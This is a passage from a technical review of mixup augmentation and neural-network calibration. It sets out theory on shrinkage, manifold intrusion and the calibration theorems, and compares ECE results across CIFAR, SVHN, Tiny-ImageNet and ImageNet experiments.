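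The forecast fails because the label noise εᵢ is not independent of the image. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so independent noise would average out, and the best output would be exactly the shrunk label. But the same θ and partner determine both εᵢ and δᵢ, so a blend that contains more of a cat photograph also has a larger cat entry in its label. At α = 1, the true class's entry varies between 0.5 and 1 from blend to blend, and the image carries information about where in that range it falls. A network that could recover λ from the image would minimize the loss by outputting each blend's own label. For an unmixed photograph, λ is 1 and the label is one-hot, so this network's confidence would be 1.

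Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, for a finite training set and classifiers flexible enough to take almost any value at any point. If λ has a continuous distribution, the classifier that minimizes the mixup loss gives every unmixed training picture a probability of 1 for its own class. Blends of other pictures have zero probability of landing exactly on a given training picture, so only the picture blended with itself determines the best output there. The output also varies continuously around the training pictures, provided none of them lies on a straight line between a picture of another class and any other training picture.

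The mixup loss doesn't require under-confidence on clean images, but it provides very little evidence about them. At α = 1, only 2% of draws give one image more than 99% of the weight, compared with 42% at α = 0.2. Chidambaram and colleagues calculate that training includes only about one truly unmixed image per pass through the training set. With strong mixing, the network's output on clean images therefore depends mostly on how it extrapolates from mixed ones.

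A small calculation shows how that can lower confidence. Take blends of one cat and one dog, with λ as the share of cat. To match the label, the margin between the cat and dog logits must be log(λ/(1 − λ)). This is 1.1 at λ = 0.75, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Suppose the network's margin must be linear in λ, with the form m(2λ − 1). The value of m that minimizes the mixup loss is about 3.5 at α = 0.2 and 2.6 at α = 1, and it approaches 2 as mixing gets stronger. The confidence on an unmixed cat is then 0.97 at α = 0.2, 0.93 at α = 1 and 0.88 in the limit. The straight line fits the common blends fairly well but misses the steep rise near λ = 1, where the clean cat pictures are.

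The function a deep network learns can curve much more than this, but mixup seems to favor gradual change. Carratino and colleagues approximated the effect of the noise with a second-order Taylor expansion, which gave the loss on the shrunk data plus several penalties. One penalty pulls the network's slope toward that of a linear model fitted to the same data. When they trained a small LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, its accuracy and loss curves closely followed those of real mixup, and its confidence fell in a similar way. However, they had to drop one penalty that made training unstable, and the expansion is accurate only for small noise, while blending two images almost equally adds a lot of noise. In their tests, mixup-trained networks had the smallest penalties but not the lowest loss on the shrunk data, as expected if the shrunk label only partly determines the output.

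The calculation also agrees in direction with *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025), which reports that confidence falls rapidly as α grows, until the network is under-confident.

### Manifold intrusion

Another possible cause of low confidence is a blend that looks like a real picture of something else. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call this manifold intrusion. The data manifold is the set of inputs that are valid pictures, each with a single correct class. Most blends fall outside the manifold. Intrusion happens when a blend falls on it and the blend's soft label conflicts with the correct label. In their example, an equal blend of a handwritten 1 and 5 looks like an 8, but its label is half "1" and half "5".

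If this happens over a whole range of mixing weights, no function can match both the real labels and the mixed ones. The network has to compromise, which Guo, Mao and Zhang describe as a form of under-fitting. It may then give a real 8 too low a probability of being an 8. Thulasidasan and colleagues suggest that intrusion could explain under-confidence at large α, where near-equal blends are common. These blends look least like their source images, so they can most easily resemble a third class.

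Chidambaram and colleagues built a minimal case with three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 2. The outer two belong to class 1 and the middle one to class 2. An equal blend of the outer points lands on the middle point with a label that is entirely class 1. They trained a two-layer network on blends of these points:

| Mixing strength α | Probability of the correct class at the middle point |
|---|---|
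| 1 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.40 |
| 128 | 0.35 |

At α = 1, the network classifies the middle point correctly but with reduced confidence. With much stronger mixing, it misclassifies the point. Intrusion can therefore reduce confidence even when mixing is too weak to cause errors.

Chidambaram and colleagues measured how close blends of photographs come to pictures of classes other than the two in the blend. They used α = 1024, which makes nearly every blend close to half and half. The smallest distance to a training picture of another class was 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. Deep networks can change their output over far shorter distances, so they can fit both the blends and the real pictures. An 18-layer ResNet trained with α = 1024 came within 1% of standard training's accuracy on the original training pictures.

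This is good evidence that outright collisions are rare in these datasets, but weaker evidence about confidence. The test measured distance in pixels and checked whether the right class ranked first, and a network could pass while giving that class a probability of 0.8. The distances also leave out the two classes in each blend. A half-and-half blend of two cats may look rather like one of a cat and a dog, although only the first has a one-hot label.

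*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes reducing conflicts by blending only examples that are close together, and notes that two blends can contradict each other as well as the original data. Conflicts can still occur when the blending is done in the hidden layers, according to *Mixup Regularization* (2025), because the network's internal representation may not keep the classes suitably apart.

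### When mixup provably improves calibration

Two sets of theorems reach a more favorable conclusion. In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied two equally common classes, +1 and −1. An example x from class y is a list of p numbers with mean yθ* and independent Gaussian noise of known variance, here set to 1. The classifier computes an estimate θ̂ of θ* by averaging xᵢyᵢ over n training examples, rather than by minimizing a loss. It predicts the sign of the score v = θ̂·x, with confidence 1/(1 + exp(−2|v|)), which would be correct if θ̂ equalled θ*.

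The estimate contains an error in each of its p coordinates. Together these errors add about p/n to the squared length of θ̂ without improving its direction, so the scores are too large. The true probability of being right at score v is 1/(1 + exp(−2r|v|)), with

r ≈ ‖θ*‖² / (‖θ*‖² + p/n)

When p/n is close to 0, r is close to 1 and the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated. When p is comparable to n, r is well below 1 and the classifier is over-confident.

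Computing the same estimate from mixed examples multiplies θ̂ by a constant, apart from a term that becomes negligible in large samples. For λ drawn from Beta(α, α), the constant is (α + 1)/(2α + 1), which is 2/3 at α = 1 and never falls below 1/2. Shrinking θ̂ lowers confidence but rarely changes the sign of the score, so accuracy stays about the same. In this model, mixup at α = 1 is equivalent to temperature scaling with T fixed at 1.5.

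Whether that helps depends on where confidence started. With ‖θ*‖ = 1, an example whose original score is 2 gives these values:

| p/n | True accuracy | Confidence without mixup | Confidence with mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

In the first row mixup removes part of the over-confidence. In the second there was almost none to remove, and mixup creates under-confidence.

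The theorems generalize the two rows. When n and p are large enough and p/n is within a certain range above zero, mixup with some Beta distribution for λ has a lower ECE than the unmixed classifier. If p/n tends to zero, mixup has a higher ECE for every fixed Beta distribution. A third theorem shows that when the classes are far enough apart, the first small step from no mixing toward some mixing reduces ECE, and reduces it more when p/n is larger. The benefit also extends to test data from a moderately different distribution.

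Zhang, Deng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using α = 1. They varied the width from 10 to 3,000 units per layer and the number of hidden layers from 1 to 24. Mixup lowered ECE in the larger networks but could raise it in the small ones.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study a different problem, in which two classes overlap and some inputs belong to either with equal probability. The correct prediction for such an input is a probability of one half for each class. They model standard training as producing a network that fits every training label with a large margin and whose logits barely change near many training points. The network is therefore highly confident throughout the overlap, sometimes in one class and sometimes in the other. To support the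 large-margin assumption, they trained a 50-layer ResNeXt on CIFAR-10 and found that its largest logit on the training images averaged 14.6, compared with 0.4 for the second largest.

Temperature scaling can't repair such a network. It can only flatten a confident wrong prediction toward equal probabilities for all K classes, but the correct prediction splits the probability between two classes. Chidambaram and Ge measure the error by KL divergence, the extra log loss from using the predicted probabilities instead of the true ones. They prove that when the classes overlap substantially, this error grows in proportion to log K, even at the best possible temperature. With their version of mixup, the error stays below a constant that doesn't depend on K or the amount of overlap, because points in the overlap are blends of examples from both classes.

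That version blends d + 1 points when each example consists of d numbers, whereas ordinary mixup blends two. The proof needs the extra points because blends of two points lie on line segments, which have no volume in more than one dimension. The proof also requires the blended points to be fairly close together, the classes that don't overlap to be far apart, and confidence to stay below a limit wherever there are no blends. The authors conjecture that two points are enough for real networks.

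### Do these theorems conflict with shrinkage?

Both models start from an over-confident classifier. In the Gaussian model, the over-confidence comes from estimating many parameters from few examples, and in the overlap model it comes from fitting labels that are partly random. Mixup lowers confidence in both. The theorem on small p/n shows that the starting point matters, because the same reduction in confidence does harm when the classifier is already well calibrated.

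The overlap theorem also allows under-confidence. If a picture is certainly a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.775, the KL divergence is only 0.25. A network could make an error of that size on every unambiguous picture and still satisfy the theorem, which only requires the error to stay below a constant.

Chidambaram and Ge ran an experiment that shows the change from harm to benefit. They drew two classes of examples, each a list of 300 numbers, from Gaussian distributions whose means differed by the same amount μ in every coordinate. A smaller μ means more overlap. They trained networks on 4,000 examples, either with standard training followed by temperature scaling or with mixup on blends of two, three or five examples. The ECEs are below, beside the best accuracy that any classifier could reach:

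| μ | Best possible accuracy | Standard training with temperature scaling | Mixup, two examples | Mixup, three examples | Mixup, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 53% | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Each additional example in the mix improved calibration when the classes overlapped heavily and the standard network was badly over-confident, but worsened calibration when the classes barely overlapped. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, mixing more than three images led to under-confidence.

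Hu and colleagues report a similar reversal within a single pair of networks. Mixup raised the ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures but lowered it from 17.6% to 12.4% on the same pictures corrupted by blur, noise and other effects. Corruption reduces accuracy, and if the standard network's confidence doesn't fall as far, the network is left over-confident, which mixup can correct. This probably explains the reversal, but the paper doesn't report whether the networks were over-confident or under-confident on the corrupted pictures.

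### From theorems to trained networks

A CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the overlap theorem would apply to blends of 3,073 pictures at a time. The Gaussian theorems apply to a linear classifier that isn't trained by minimizing a loss, but Chidambaram and colleagues analyzed linear models trained with cross-entropy on Gaussian data with far more dimensions than examples. They found that mixup and standard training almost always learn the same direction and can differ only in scale, which affects only confidence in a linear model. In a deep network, mixup also changes the learned features and often changes accuracy, so both coordinates of a point on the reliability diagram can move.

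Some theory of deep networks assumes that training can place the features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) wherever the loss is lowest. In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) treat these features as a free variable for every pair of classes and every λ, and assume that the final layer's class vectors have equal lengths and are evenly spread. In the solution, blends of two pictures from the same class have the same features whatever λ is, while the features of blends across classes change with λ. An unmixed picture has the same one-hot target as a blend within its class, so it gets the same features, and only weight decay keeps its confidence below 1.

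This matches much of what happened in trained networks, where features of same-class blends clustered around the class vectors and features of cross-class blends lined up along the boundaries between classes. But leaving the features free amounts to assuming that the network can always recover λ, which ignores the difficulty of extending a pattern from blends to clean photographs. Fisher and colleagues explain mixup's good calibration by noting that confidence and accuracy fall together as λ approaches one half. This argument is about blends, and it applies to test pictures only to the extent that their features resemble those of blends.

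The quantity p/n is hard to interpret for a deep network too. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights, more than 200 for each CIFAR-10 training picture. Judged by parameter count alone, it is far into the range where mixup should help. Thulasidasan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.023 without mixup, 0.019 at α = 0.4 and 0.10 at α = 1. These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that some mixing distribution helps, though the small improvement at α = 0.4 could be noise. But the theorem doesn't give the strength at which mixup starts to do harm. In the Gaussian model that strength depends on r, which has a formula. For a deep network, the nearest equivalent of r is how over-confident the same network would have been without mixup, which can only be found by training it that way.

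## Experiments that vary the strength of mixing

Several groups have trained the same network without mixup and at different mixing strengths, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019) concluded that mixup makes networks significantly better calibrated. Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, found that it made calibration worse on four of five datasets. Both studies, and all the comparisons below, use single networks and the ECE measured before any temperature scaling.

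### The 2019 experiments

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16 and several ResNets for 200 epochs on small image collections, and reported calibration at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. At very low α the networks behaved much like those from standard training, as expected. ECE was lowest at α between 0.2 and 0.4, then rose. For an 18-layer ResNet they give these figures (an ECE of 2.3% is the same as 0.023):

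| Dataset | Mixing strength α | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no mixup | 95.1% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 96.2% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 96.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | no mixup | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 79.5% | 9.1% |

They attribute the high ECE at α = 1 to under-confidence. On CIFAR-10, moving from α = 0.4 to α = 1 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points but multiplies the ECE by five, so someone who tunes α for accuracy could easily choose the worse-calibrated setting.

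The gains at moderate α are much less certain than the losses at α = 1. The gain on CIFAR-10 could be noise. On CIFAR-100, another table in the same paper gives an ECE of 4.7%, not 3.5%, for a mixup network with exactly the same accuracy. An ECE of 4.7% is hardly better than that of standard training.

Researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs to test whether longer training with mixup would bring over-confidence back, since confidence keeps rising during standard training after accuracy levels off. Without mixup, the training loss fell to about zero early on. With mixup, it stayed well above zero to the end, and the ECE showed no upward trend. When the training data are random blends, a network almost never trains on the same example twice, which makes memorization much harder.

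Training length did matter for manifold mixup, which blends hidden-layer activations. An 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 22% after 200 epochs and 6% after 2,000, while its accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, the ECE of an 18-layer network rose from 4.7% to 7.7%. The longer runs also used a different learning-rate schedule, so the number of epochs may not fully explain these changes.

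### Four networks on four datasets

The most systematic comparison is from 2023. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets, each without mixup and at three mixing strengths. They ran every combination three times and averaged the last ten epochs of each run. Averaging their ECEs over the four networks gives:

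| Dataset | No mixup | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.5% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% | 2.5% | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 6.3% |

Mixup gave a lower ECE than standard training in 14 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset at α = 0.1, in 8 at α = 0.5 and in 7 at α = 1. Nearly all the cases where it failed to lower ECE at the two higher strengths were on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the networks were already fairly well calibrated with standard training. On Tiny-ImageNet, where ECE was above 20% with standard training, mixup lowered it for every network at every mixing strength.

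The 18-layer ResNet shows the contrast at its sharpest. At α = 1, its ECE rose from 2.15% to 14.8% on SVHN and fell from 23.2% to 6.85% on Tiny-ImageNet. This doesn't require mixup to act differently on the two datasets. Suppose a network is over-confident by c percentage points without mixup, and mixup raises accuracy minus mean confidence by d points. If the error has the same sign at every level of confidence, then

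ECE without mixup = c
ECE with mixup = |c − d|

The second is smaller than the first only if d is less than 2c. Mixup can therefore overshoot and still improve the ECE, as long as the overshoot is smaller than the original error.

On SVHN, c is about 2, so mixup helps only if it moves the gap by less than about 4 points. It moved the gap by about 17, which made calibration much worse. The network was wrong on only 5.5% of the test images, so at least 9.3 points of the 14.8-point ECE are under-confidence. On Tiny-ImageNet, c is about 23, so the limit is about 46. Mixup moved the gap by about 16 points if the network stayed over-confident, or 30 if it became under-confident. The ECE alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but both shifts are well below the limit, so mixup improved calibration substantially in either case.

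Wang and colleagues also trained the 110-layer ResNet at eight mixing strengths, doubling α each time from 0.01 to 1.28. The best α differed between datasets, and a well-chosen α helped most on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They conclude that reports about mixup conflict because they used different values of α. I think the effect depends on α relative to how over-confident the model was without mixup, since in their table α = 1 helps on one dataset and harms on another.

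Networks that are similarly over-confident without mixup can still need different values of α. On CIFAR-100, all four networks started with an ECE between 10.9% and 12.5%. The three deeper ones had their lowest ECEs, about 3.9%, at α = 0.5. The 18-layer network had its lowest, 2.4%, at α = 0.1, and its ECE was back up to 10.8% at α = 0.5. Because the ECE fell and then rose again, the network had probably become about as under-confident as it was originally over-confident. This still counts as one of the eight cases where mixup at α = 0.5 reduced the ECE, because the network started at 10.9%.

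The size of the shift therefore depends on the network too. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence group, depends on network size in the same way as the ECE.

A lower ECE can also come with lower accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, α = 1 cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 20.7% to 5.0%, but its accuracy fell from 48.5% to 42.6%.

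### Small training sets

Networks trained on few images tend to be badly over-confident, so mixup has more to correct. Rahaman and Thiery studied this case with 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, 5,000 from CIFAR-100, and small samples from Imagewoof, which has photographs of ten dog breeds, and from a set of retinal photographs taken in screening for diabetic eye disease. They drew reliability curves for single networks at several values of α. The curves generally moved upward as α increased, from over-confidence toward under-confidence.

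For the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they averaged the results of 30 networks per recipe:

| Training recipe | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 49.9% | 23.4% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 63.7% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary augmentation and mixup | 66.5% | 7.0% |

Ordinary augmentation, such as rotating a picture or adjusting its brightness without changing its label, raised accuracy by 14 points but lowered the ECE by less than 3. Adding mixup raised accuracy slightly and lowered the ECE by almost 14 points.

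Rahaman and Thiery used α = 1 in their main experiments. With the same α, Wang and colleagues saw the ECE of an 18-layer ResNet trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set rise from 3.3% to 12.1%. That training set is fifty times larger than Rahaman and Thiery's. The training recipes differ in other ways, but the starting ECEs, 20.7% for Rahaman and Thiery and 3.3% for Wang and colleagues, are enough to explain the opposite results.

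Even with few images, the ECE rose slightly again at high α on both CIFAR samples, as the networks began to be under-confident. Accuracy, cross-entropy and the Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label) kept improving. Cross-entropy and the Brier score depend on picking the right class as well as on calibration, so a gain in accuracy can outweigh some under-confidence.

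Strong mixing can leave networks poorly calibrated even when the training set is small. With 1,000 training images from Imagenette, a collection of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, single networks trained with mixup had 78.7% accuracy and an ECE of 14.5%.

### Where mixup made calibration worse

Maroñas and colleagues used ResNets, wide ResNets and DenseNets, with and without dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Besides the usual small benchmarks they included two collections of larger photographs, Caltech Birds with 200 species and Stanford Cars with 196 models of car. For those two they started from networks already trained on ImageNet. Averaged over all networks, the results were:

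| Dataset | Accuracy, no mixup | Accuracy, mixup | ECE, no mixup | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 96.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 80.0% | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 96.4% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Birds | 78.5% | 79.6% | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Cars | 86.7% | 86.7% | 2.1% | 18.1% |

On Cars, the cross-entropy on test images rose from 0.52 to 0.71 while accuracy didn't change, so the worse calibration is not an artifact of how ECE groups predictions. Over-confidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, which was 13.3%, so at least 4.8 of the 18.1 points of ECE must come from under-confidence. The same calculation is inconclusive for Birds, but it is hard to see how mixup would have made those networks more over-confident.

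Maroñas and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that mixup forces confidence to change linearly between classes, regardless of how often each class occurs in between. They expect good calibration only if the data have that linear structure, and suggest that CIFAR-100 does. They don't test this explanation separately, so it's hard to know how much weight to give it.

Their second explanation is that their networks were deeper than those in the 2019 experiments. But greater depth seems more likely to help mixup improve calibration, because Guo and colleagues had found that deeper networks are more over-confident, which gives mixup more to correct. Also, among the CIFAR-100 networks without dropout, mixup failed to improve calibration only for the 18-layer ResNet, the same design that did worst on CIFAR-100 in the 2023 comparison.

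A simpler explanation is that mixup's effect depended on the starting ECE. Mixup worsened calibration on the four datasets where the starting ECE was below 4% and improved it on the one where it was above 11%. Mixing was also strong, at least on the CIFAR datasets, where Maroñas and colleagues used the original mixup paper's α of 1. For datasets without a value in that paper, they tuned α on validation images.

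### The same α in different hands

It would be convenient if α between 0.2 and 0.4 were always safe. More recent work suggests that it isn't. Hu and colleagues varied α for an 18-layer ResNet and tested it on ordinary and corrupted pictures. The ECEs below are from 2025 or later, with the row for no mixup taken from a separate set of runs:

| Mixing strength α | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
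|---|---|---|---|---|
| no mixup | 3.3% | 10.1% | 17.6% | 27.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.4 | 11.4% | 12.6% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.6 | 11.3% | 12.8% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 15.0% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

At α = 0.4 on CIFAR-10, the ECE is 11.4% in Hu and colleagues' experiments, compared with 1.9% in Thulasidasan and colleagues' 2019 experiments. At least 7 of the 11.4 points come from under-confidence. The two groups used closely related networks, and their accuracies are within 0.4 points of each other. One difference is that Hu and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly, while Thulasidasan and colleagues lowered it in steps and reported the best epoch. Nobody has tested whether this explains the gap in ECE.

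Chance could also have affected the results, because Hu and colleagues used a single random seed. Their ECE more than quadruples between α = 0.2 and 0.4 and then stays flat up to 0.6, whereas the effect should grow gradually. But they trained twice at α = 1 on different hardware and got ECEs of 14.0% and 14.7% on CIFAR-10, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly ten points.

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup at α = 1 gave worse calibration than standard training on clean pictures but better calibration on corrupted ones. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, its ECE was less than half that of standard training. Every mixing strength gave better calibration than standard training on the corrupted pictures of both datasets.

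The trend was similar for manifold mixup. As its α increased from 0.4 to 2, the ECE rose from 13.9% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.0% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

Two other papers from 2025 plot ECE against α on CIFAR-10. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, under-confidence appeared gradually once α exceeded 0.1. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* reports that, for a 50-layer ResNet, large values of α tended to give better accuracy than small ones, but also under-confidence and a higher ECE. The α at which mixing becomes too strong thus varies from about 0.1 to somewhere above 0.4, even on one dataset.

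### Why both claims can be true

Because so many groups have used CIFAR-100, it's possible to compare the effect of mixup across training recipes while holding the test images fixed. One more source is *Co-Mixup* (2021), which proposes a more elaborate way to choose and combine images and uses ordinary mixup as a baseline. The rows run from the lowest starting ECE to the highest:

| CIFAR-100 experiment | ECE, no mixup | ECE, mixup |
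|---|---|---|
| *Co-Mixup* | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues, 18-layer ResNet | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, 18-layer ResNet | 10.1% | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 18-layer ResNet | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Maroñas and colleagues, average | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, small wide ResNet | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 110-layer ResNet | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, 110-layer ResNet | 17.9% | 5.4% |
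| *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, wide ResNet | 21.6% | 4.5% |

Mixup raised the ECE in all four experiments where it was below 11% without mixup, and lowered it in all three where it was above 11.8%. Between those values, mixup raised the ECE for one small network and otherwise lowered it. The rows from the four named groups use α = 1, but the other three may not, so the table is a rough guide and the crossover near 11% shouldn't be treated as a constant.

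Moderate mixing improves calibration. Strong mixing improves it if the network was very over-confident, but harms it if the network was already nearly calibrated. The experimental results hardly disagree once α and the starting ECE are taken into account, apart from the unexplained difference at α = 0.4.

In the first column of the table, standard training on one dataset gave ECEs from 3.9% to 21.6%, so the starting over-confidence depends on the whole training recipe and not just the dataset. Starting ECEs on Tiny-ImageNet also vary widely. The 50-layer ResNet of Wang and colleagues started at 20.5%, and mixup at α = 1 brought it down to 7.4%. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, a more accurate 50-layer ResNet started at 4.4% and mixup lowered that only to 3.9%, while a 101-layer one rose from 2.5% to 4.0%. A weakly trained baseline can therefore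 make mixup look much more helpful than it would be for a carefully trained network.

### What small benchmarks cannot show

Most of these sweeps used images 32 or 64 pixels wide, and the results don't carry over directly to ImageNet. In *Co-Mixup*, ordinary mixup raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but lowered it from 5.9% to 1.2% on ImageNet. Based on the CIFAR-100 table, mixup should have worsened the calibration of a network that starts at 5.9%. Weaker mixing might explain the difference, since the original mixup paper found α between 0.1 and 0.4 best for ImageNet and used 1 for CIFAR. But a comparison at one strength per dataset can't separate the effect of α from the effect of the data.

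Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested mixup on ImageNet, with a 50-layer ResNet and a 101-layer ResNeXt. Both networks were better calibrated with mixup than with standard training, and their accuracy was about 0.4 points higher than with the other methods tested. Mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing on the ResNeXt but not on the ResNet.

Small benchmarks are also a poor guide to networks that start from pretrained weights. The Birds and Cars networks started with ECEs close to 2% and had the largest increases that Maroñas and colleagues recorded, although the pictures were larger and more realistic than CIFAR's. Networks are commonly pretrained on a large collection and then trained briefly on a smaller one, and a sweep over α with networks trained from scratch doesn't measure how much mixing a pretrained network can tolerate.

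## Experiments that separate mixed labels from mixed images

Raising α mixes images more evenly and softens their labels at the same time, so varying α can't show which change lowers confidence. To find out, researchers have trained networks with only one part of mixup, either mixed images or mixed labels.

### Blended images with hard labels

Mixup might improve calibration simply by supplying more varied data, which is harder to memorize. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this by blending images as usual but giving each blend the one-hot label of whichever class made up more of it, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog was labeled "cat". The network got the same variety of images as with ordinary mixup, but no soft labels.

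Mixup's calibration benefit disappeared on several datasets and networks when Thulasidasan and colleagues mixed the images but kept hard labels, so more varied images alone did not produce it. They concluded that hard labels contribute to over-confidence, because a label that gives some probability to a second class stops the largest logit from growing far above the others.

The rule for choosing the hard label matters because confidence depends on the average label that goes with an image. Suppose each blend took one of its two labels at random, so that the 70/30 blend was labeled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. Every label would be one-hot, but the average loss would equal that of ordinary mixup because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Under the nearer-class rule, a 70/30 blend and a 51/49 blend are both always labeled "cat", so the network can lower its loss by being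 nearly certain about both.

The same paper also has results for the opposite case, soft labels on unmixed images. An 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing at ε = 0.1 had an accuracy of 95.5% and an ECE of 8.9%, compared with an ECE of 2.3% for standard training. Over-confidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, here 4.5 points, so at least 4.4 points must come from under-confidence. Soft labels can therefore make a network under-confident without blended images.

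### Four partial versions of mixup

Wang and colleagues took mixup apart more systematically in 2023. They started from the decomposition by Carratino and colleagues, in which θ is the share of the dominant picture, θ̄ is its mean, and x̄ and ȳ are the average image and label. Each of their four variants keeps only part of the method:

| Variant | Training image | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
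| Mixup-DT (data transformation) | x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄) | ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ) | lower |
| Mixup-TO (targets only) | xᵢ | θyᵢ + (1 − θ)yⱼ | lower |
| Mixup-SC (same class) | θxᵢ + (1 − θ)xⱼ, where yᵢ = yⱼ | yᵢ | higher |
| Mixup-IO (inputs only) | θxᵢ + (1 − θ)xⱼ | yᵢ | higher |

Mixup-DT shrinks images and labels toward their averages but leaves out the random noise. Mixup-TO trains the network on unmixed images with mixed labels. Mixup-SC blends two images of the same class, so the label stays one-hot. Mixup-IO blends images of any classes and keeps the dominant image's label, the same method as the hard-label experiment of 2019.

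The two variants with soft labels made networks less confident during training than the two with one-hot labels. Mixup-TO shows the effect of the labels most clearly because it leaves the images unchanged. Unlike the mixed images in full mixup, its photographs contain no information about θ or the partner's class, so the output with the lowest average loss is the shrunk label, which was a poor forecast for full mixup. At α = 1 with ten classes, that label gives the true class 0.775, the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.25.

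Wang and colleagues compared the variants by calibrated ECE, the error that remains after temperature scaling. Averaged over ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers, all trained from scratch, their results are:

| Training recipe | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.76% | 0.73% | 2.51% | 1.31% |
| Mixup-DT (soft labels) | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.75% | 2.06% |
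| Mixup-TO (soft labels) | 1.31% | 1.52% | 4.08% | 1.68% |
| Mixup-SC (one-hot labels) | 0.54% | 0.62% | 1.81% | 1.59% |
| Mixup-IO (one-hot labels) | 0.59% | 0.51% | 1.97% | 1.64% |

On the first three datasets, the soft-label variants have two to three times the calibrated ECE of the one-hot variants, with standard training in between. The lowest CIFAR-10 values are about as low as can be measured, because with 10,000 test images, sampling noise would give even a perfectly calibrated network of this accuracy an ECE of roughly half a percentage point.

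Tiny-ImageNet doesn't fit the pattern so well. Standard training had the lowest calibrated ECE there, and Mixup-TO was almost level with Mixup-IO. With the 110-layer network, though, Mixup-TO had the lowest calibrated ECE of all the methods tested, at 1.28%. But when Wang and colleagues started a 152-layer network from pretrained weights, the gap between soft and one-hot labels was the largest in the study. The two soft-label variants had calibrated ECEs of 4.83% and 6.60%, compared with 1.19% and 1.68% for the two one-hot variants and 1.96% for standard training.

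One-hot labels had a cost in accuracy:

| Training recipe | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.9% | 94.7% | 74.9% | 47.8% |
| Full mixup, α = 1 | 95.5% | 96.2% | 78.5% | 46.4% |
| Mixup-DT | 95.6% | 93.7% | 71.0% | 36.0% |
| Mixup-TO | 95.9% | 94.5% | 76.4% | 46.6% |
| Mixup-SC | 95.1% | 94.8% | 73.8% | 44.1% |
| Mixup-IO | 94.8% | 95.3% | 75.1% | 44.7% |

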